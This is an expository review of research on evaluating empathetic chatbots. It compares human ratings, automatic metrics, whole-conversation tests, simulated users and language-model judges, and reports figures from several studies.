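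People's ratings also depend on who they think wrote the reply. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) reports an experiment that tested the effects of the actual and supposed author separately. Messages written by AI made recipients feel more heard than messages written by people, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. The Hebrew University Psychology Department reports the same effect from nine studies with over 6,000 participants, who rated AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them.

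*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), the paper on those nine studies, found that even without an AI label, people gave lower ratings to supposedly human replies when they suspected that AI had helped. This effect may therefore also be present in blind comparisons, since a rater who recognises the usual AI template can guess that AI wrote the reply.

The penalty for an AI label tends to be modest. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, labelling advice as AI-written lowered its empathy rating by 0.27 standard deviations, and labelling it as the joint work of a human and AI lowered it by 0.26. This penalty doesn't always outweigh the difference in wording. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, participants preferred AI-drafted messages whatever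 they were told about the author, and rated them 0.43 points out of 5 higher on feeling cared for.

The same people can choose one source of empathy more often but rate another source's replies higher. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, had participants imagine a painful situation, such as arriving to find that their father had died, and choose between truthfully labelled human and AI sources for a reply. Participants chose the human in 57% to 62% of trials in three studies, but they rated the AI replies higher. The AI replies led by 0.83 points on empathy when student assistants had written the human replies, but by only 0.18 points when the human replies came from people selected for writing good ones.

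A metric that reads only the reply gives the same score whatever the label. It could predict the ratings in this experiment fairly well, but not the choices, which people made before seeing a reply. When raters compare two chatbots and know that both are chatbots, the label probably matters less because it applies to both.

### What a low correlation proves

Because all these things influence human ratings, a metric can disagree with them for reasons other than its own flaws. Mehri and colleagues make this argument about dialogue metrics in general in a 2022 workshop report. They note that many human studies are too small and poorly define what they measure, and that the same annotator may give different scores in a different mood. A low correlation can also mean that the metric measures a different quality from the one the raters judge. For example, a program could detect questions perfectly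 and still correlate weakly with preference, because people don't always want to be asked a question.

The report therefore recommends measuring what a conversation achieves as well as how people rate it. Researchers can test students before and after they use a tutoring program, or count how often users follow a system's recommendations, and then check whether a metric predicts those results. The steps in the coaching study are one such measure, although 13 users were too few to show whether empathy affected it.

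However, this argument could excuse any metric, since its developers can always say it measures something the raters didn't have in mind. To make the defence convincing, they have to specify what the metric measures and find independent evidence for it, such as expert agreement on explorations. Mehri and colleagues don't use the argument to dismiss human judgement. They concede that nobody had yet shown that correlations with human ratings lead to wrong conclusions about which metric is better, and they still want metrics to predict human judgements strongly, especially for qualities on which people agree.

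Even when user ratings are noisy, they still measure which coach users want. A user who prefers the direct coach is not making an error that an expert or a language model could correct. Researchers can improve a noisy estimate by asking more users, but replacing the ratings with EPITOME scores would measure something other than what users want.

The claim is strongest for the recipients themselves, and some evidence from medicine supports it. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* found almost no correlation (0.12) between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the clinician's empathy. The patients' ratings were associated with their anxiety, satisfaction and emotional well-being after the consultation, but the clinicians' ratings were not associated with any of these. The patients reported both the empathy and the outcomes, so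 a good mood could have made all their answers more positive. But *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses with a similar result, in which patients' ratings of empathy predicted the success of psychotherapy better than therapists' or observers' ratings did.

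## Single replies and whole conversations: the comparison of 21 empathetic systems

In most human evaluations of empathetic chatbots, raters judge a single reply, so they can't tell whether the chatbot repeats itself or stops making sense two messages later. In their 2024 survey of 21 empathetic systems, Lee and colleagues argue that single-reply tests hide faults that anyone reading more of the output would notice.

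Researchers had tested 17 of the 21 systems with A/B comparisons and 12 with BLEU. The human tests typically used single exchanges, each a message and a reply, and divided them among many crowdworkers. To show the weakness of this design, Lee and colleagues describe a program with only two replies: "I'm happy to hear that" for positive messages and "I'm sorry to hear that" for negative ones. If someone writes "My cat is sick", the second reply is empathetic, relevant and fluent. It suits the next negative message just as well, and a different judge will probably approve of it too. Since no judge sees both exchanges, none notices that the program gives every negative message the same reply.

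Lee and colleagues did not test this program on people, so it remains a thought experiment. But the problem lies in the design of the human test as much as in the metrics. BLEU, BERTScore and the EPITOME classifiers also score each reply separately, so such a program could get high scores from both a metric and a panel of raters without being good.

### Nine systems on the same 5,255 prompts

Lee and colleagues re-ran all nine systems in the survey that had public code and were trained on EmpatheticDialogues, including the original system from Rashkin and colleagues. Lee's team split the 2,547 test conversations into 5,255 contexts, each ending with a message from the speaker, and had every system write the next reply. The earlier replies in each context came from the recorded human listener, so no system had to continue from its own output.

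To measure repetition, a program finds the word sequence with the highest product of length and frequency, such as "I am so sorry", and replaces it everywhere with a placeholder. It repeats this until no sequence of two or more words occurs twice. The shortened replies are called templates, and two replies share a template only if the original replies are identical. The table therefore counts how many different replies a system gives. It also counts how many different words those replies begin with.

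| Source | Different replies | Share of 5,255 | Different opening words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human replies | 5,201 | 99.0% | 407 |
| EmoCause | 4,795 | 91.2% | 759 |
| MIME | 4,719 | 89.8% | 17 |
| EmpHi | 3,386 | 64.4% | 25 |
| Original system | 2,614 | 49.7% | 37 |
| CARE | 1,921 | 36.6% | 21 |
| SEEK | 1,009 | 19.2% | 23 |
| MoEL | 984 | 18.7% | 20 |
| KEMP | 925 | 17.6% | 10 |
| CEM | 795 | 15.1% | 23 |

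Five of the eight later systems repeat themselves more than the original does. CEM used each reply six to seven times on average. Human ratings of single replies don't reveal this repetition. Qian and colleagues' annotators found CEM and EmpHi about equally empathetic, although EmpHi produces more than four times as many different replies.

The usual diversity metric can also miss repeated replies. CEM scored higher than MIME on it in CEM's own paper, but here MIME has almost six times as many different replies. This is probably because CEM reuses whole sentences, while MIME recombines a small stock of phrases.

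Lee and colleagues also found that all nine systems were less specific than the human listeners, and that all but one reflected the speaker's feelings less. The older MoEL and MIME often matched the emotional tone of the speaker's words better than newer systems did.

These results don't show how often a user would notice the repetition, because the counts cover conversations with thousands of different people. Each test conversation contains only about two replies from the listener. Suppose a chatbot gives one stock reply to a random 20% of messages. A user would see that reply twice in only 4% of two-reply conversations, but at least twice in 62% of ten-reply conversations. Lee and colleagues didn't ask people to judge whole conversations, and they consider a human study necessary before anyone uses their measures as a benchmark.

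Zhan and colleagues measured the high "stickiness" of older language models in 322 emotional-support conversations with real users, so the template in AI replies also recurs from one turn to the next.

### Talking to the chatbot before rating it

In interactive evaluation, people talk to a chatbot before they judge it. In *iEval* (Svikhnushina, Filippova and Pu, 2022), 240 crowdworkers each talked to four chatbots twice, once about a positive situation from EmpatheticDialogues and once about a negative one. The workers played the person in the situation. This produced 1,920 conversations with three chatbot replies each. The workers rated each chatbot from 1 to 5 on five qualities, then sorted the four into "Good", "Okay" and "Bad".

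Blender came first and MIME last. In one conversation with MIME, a worker played someone who was alone at night and heard strange noises. MIME began with "oh my goodness, that is not good" and a slightly garbled question. Its third reply was "i am sure that you are a good feeling." A judge who saw only the first exchange might have found MIME acceptable. Some of the variety in MIME's output is probably nonsense like this, which raises its score when a metric counts different replies.

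Of the other two chatbots, people preferred MEED in positive conversations and Plain in negative ones. In one conversation, the speaker is terrified because people are shooting near the house. MEED asks "What kind of guns?" and then asks about the kind of gun again, until the speaker asks why that matters. Plain says twice, word for word, that it doesn't have any guns and doesn't like them either. The worker rated Plain "Okay" and MEED "Bad", apparently finding Plain's repetition less annoying than questions that ignored the speaker's fear.

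Svikhnushina and colleagues then estimated how strongly each quality predicted the final ranking. Making sense had a coefficient of 1.01, empathy 0.35 and repetitiveness −0.32. For people who had experienced repetition, it mattered about as much as empathy and much less than making sense.

Even Blender had a fault that appeared only over several turns. When a speaker was devastated about failing a maths test by one per cent, Blender's second reply was about its own plans to go back to school, and the speaker ended up advising the chatbot to study.

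The study is a limited test of empathy. Blender was the largest model and MIME the smallest, so the ranking could reflect general language ability. The workers also imagined their emotions. Nobody rated single replies from the same four chatbots, so the study can't show how much the ranking changes when people judge whole conversations.

### A language model in the user's place

Interactive tests are expensive because every new chatbot needs new conversations. Svikhnushina and Pu (2023), in *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting*, replaced the crowdworkers with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The model played the speaker in the same 480 situations with the same four chatbots, then rated each conversation as bad, okay or good.

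The researchers treated each chatbot as two systems, one for positive and one for negative situations, and compared the eight average scores with those from the human study. The Pearson correlation was 0.748 with a plain prompt, 0.651 with instructions, 0.892 with three rated example conversations, and 0.954 with both examples and instructions.

The 0.954 correlation is uncertain because it comes from only eight chatbots. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.99, even assuming the eight are independent. It is also the best result of four attempts, and the researchers based the prompt on what the human study had found about these same chatbots. A fairer test would use chatbots whose results had not informed the prompt.

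The simulated users also behaved differently from people, expressing gratitude more and more often as the conversation went on, and this changed how the chatbots responded. Questions made up 27.7% of the labelled content in the chatbots' third replies to people, but only 14.3% in those to simulated users. The mix of replies was statistically the same only in the first turn, when both kinds of user had sent the same opening message. This matters for comparisons like MEED against Plain, where the chatbots' questions seem to have influenced the outcome.

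*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) criticises the field for checking mainly whether simulated and real conversations lead to similar scores, and seldom whether the conversations themselves are alike. Svikhnushina and Pu checked both. In *An Interactive Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Response Generation* (2025), Lei, Li and colleagues instead trained a simulated user with reinforcement learning, and they report that their results correlate highly with performance in real conversations.

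Single turns remain useful for finding the cause of a fault. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), a study of customer service, found that a simulator's weaknesses are easier to detect in whole conversations. But either party can make a conversation strange, so the study also compares single simulated messages with what real customers wrote at the same point.

### The effect of one poor reply

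The strongest human data come from people seeking help for themselves. For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 695 conversations from 109 employees of a large technology company. For about four weeks, the participants used one of four AI assistants whenever they wanted help with a task, a personal issue or a problem at work. Straight after each conversation, they rated every reply and then the conversation as a whole, whereas users in the coaching study summed up a week from memory. Both sets of ratings used a five-point scale and covered seven aspects of empathy, such as understanding the user's feelings and remembering earlier details.

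Participants considered empathy relevant to only 45.9% of the replies, so a metric that scores every reply for empathy would include many that users would leave out.

Conversations with at least one reply that the user rated poor on any aspect had overall ratings 0.66 points lower, after allowing for the assistant, the topic and the user's characteristics. An average over replies would probably understate this effect, since changing one of ten ratings from 4 to 1 lowers the average by only 0.3. The comparison is rough, since some conversations had several poor replies and the rest of their replies may have been weaker too. Rating each reply first may also have made participants pay more attention to the bad ones.

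A reply can look better alone than in context. In one exchange, the assistant gave seven suggestions to a participant who was struggling with several projects, and the participant answered that this was "kind of overwhelming". The assistant apologised and offered three simpler suggestions. Someone who read only that reply might credit it for the apology, but the participant rated it poor and called its empathy superficial.

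Reply length may have influenced raters in several earlier studies, but it had no significant effect here, even though the assistants' average replies ranged from 651 to 1,827 characters. The assistant that used GPT-4 with a prompt to attend to the seven aspects received overall ratings 0.35 to 0.47 points higher than those of the other three assistants.

### Scoring the course of a conversation

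*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure whether a chatbot helps someone over a whole conversation. A language model plays a user with a detailed life story and specific needs. One user is a 23-year-old who has left her job to study for an entrance exam. She wants someone to recognise her determination, has little need for study tips and dislikes slogans such as "Hard work always pays off".

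At regular intervals, a second model judges whether the chatbot's replies have brought the user closer to what she needs. It gives marks from −2 to 2 for understanding, emotional support and motivation. The score for each step is:

progress = v · (−P / ‖P‖)

Here v contains the three marks, and P contains the user's remaining needs as negative numbers. Dividing by the length of P leaves only its direction, which gives more weight to marks where the need is greater. Suppose P is (0, −3, −4), so the user needs no help with understanding, some emotional support and more motivation. The weights are then (0, 0.6, 0.8). A reply that earns 2 for motivation scores 1.6, while study tips that earn 2 for understanding score 0. A warm reply that earns 2 for emotional support but discourages her (−1 for motivation) scores 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

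The researchers tested 14 models in 30 mostly difficult scenarios. The final score combines outcome (40%), efficiency (20%) and stability (40%), and can exceed 100. Claude 4.6 Opus came first with 107.2, and Llama 3.1 8B came last with 14.3. Seed 2.0 nearly matched second-placed Gemini 3 Pro on outcome (104.07 against 104.10) but ranked sixth, partly because it scored only 59.8 on efficiency, against Gemini's 103.5. The paper attributes this to repeated reassurance that did little to move the conversation forward, though a judge of single replies could easily approve of each instance.

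Two experiments tested whether the score responds to the right things. In the first, the researchers kept 251 replies unchanged but reversed some of the user's priorities. The score fell in 72.5% of cases, by 1.22 points on average, though the median drop was only 0.17. The researchers had selected replies with positive scores. Some of those scores were probably too high by chance, so a few would have fallen anyway. In the second experiment, they replaced 98 replies with platitudes, slogans or psychological jargon. The score fell in 81.6% of cases, by 4.36 points on average.

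Neither experiment compares the score with human judgement, so the ranking of the 14 models has no human confirmation. In a small pilot study, annotators read a user's life story and rated the replies as if they were that person. They disagreed substantially, especially about unfamiliar lives such as an elite climber's, and the researchers decided not to treat the ratings as the truth.

### Disagreement about the same conversation

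Some disagreements between metrics and people should disappear when both judge whole conversations. Someone who talks to a chatbot can notice the repetition that a diversity metric detects, as the workers in the 2022 study did. The same applies to a chatbot that starts well and then becomes incoherent. No study here has rated the same chatbots both by single replies and by whole conversations and compared each result with a metric, so we don't know how much agreement would improve.

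Much disagreement remains even when the judge and people both rate whole conversations. Svikhnushina and Pu also applied their judge to 2,200 human-rated conversations with 11 general chatbots. The judge's average scores for the chatbots correlated with the human averages at 0.980, but its scores for individual conversations correlated at only 0.274. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the judge would put about 59% of random pairs of conversations in the same order as people, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of these errors disappear when the scores are averaged over each chatbot's 200 conversations.

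The result is similar for people's own conversations. Suh and colleagues gave GPT-4o 672 of these conversations in full and had it predict each user's average rating of the replies. The rank correlation between its predictions and the users' averages was 0.369. GPT-4o chose the correct level out of five 48.7% of the time, while always choosing "very good" would have been correct 46.7% of the time. It was within one level 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.0% for always choosing "good".

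Part of the remaining gap comes from expectations that users never state. One participant marked an assistant down because it "should provide some videos, examples", but had not asked it for any. Even a judge who reads the whole conversation cannot know about that wish.
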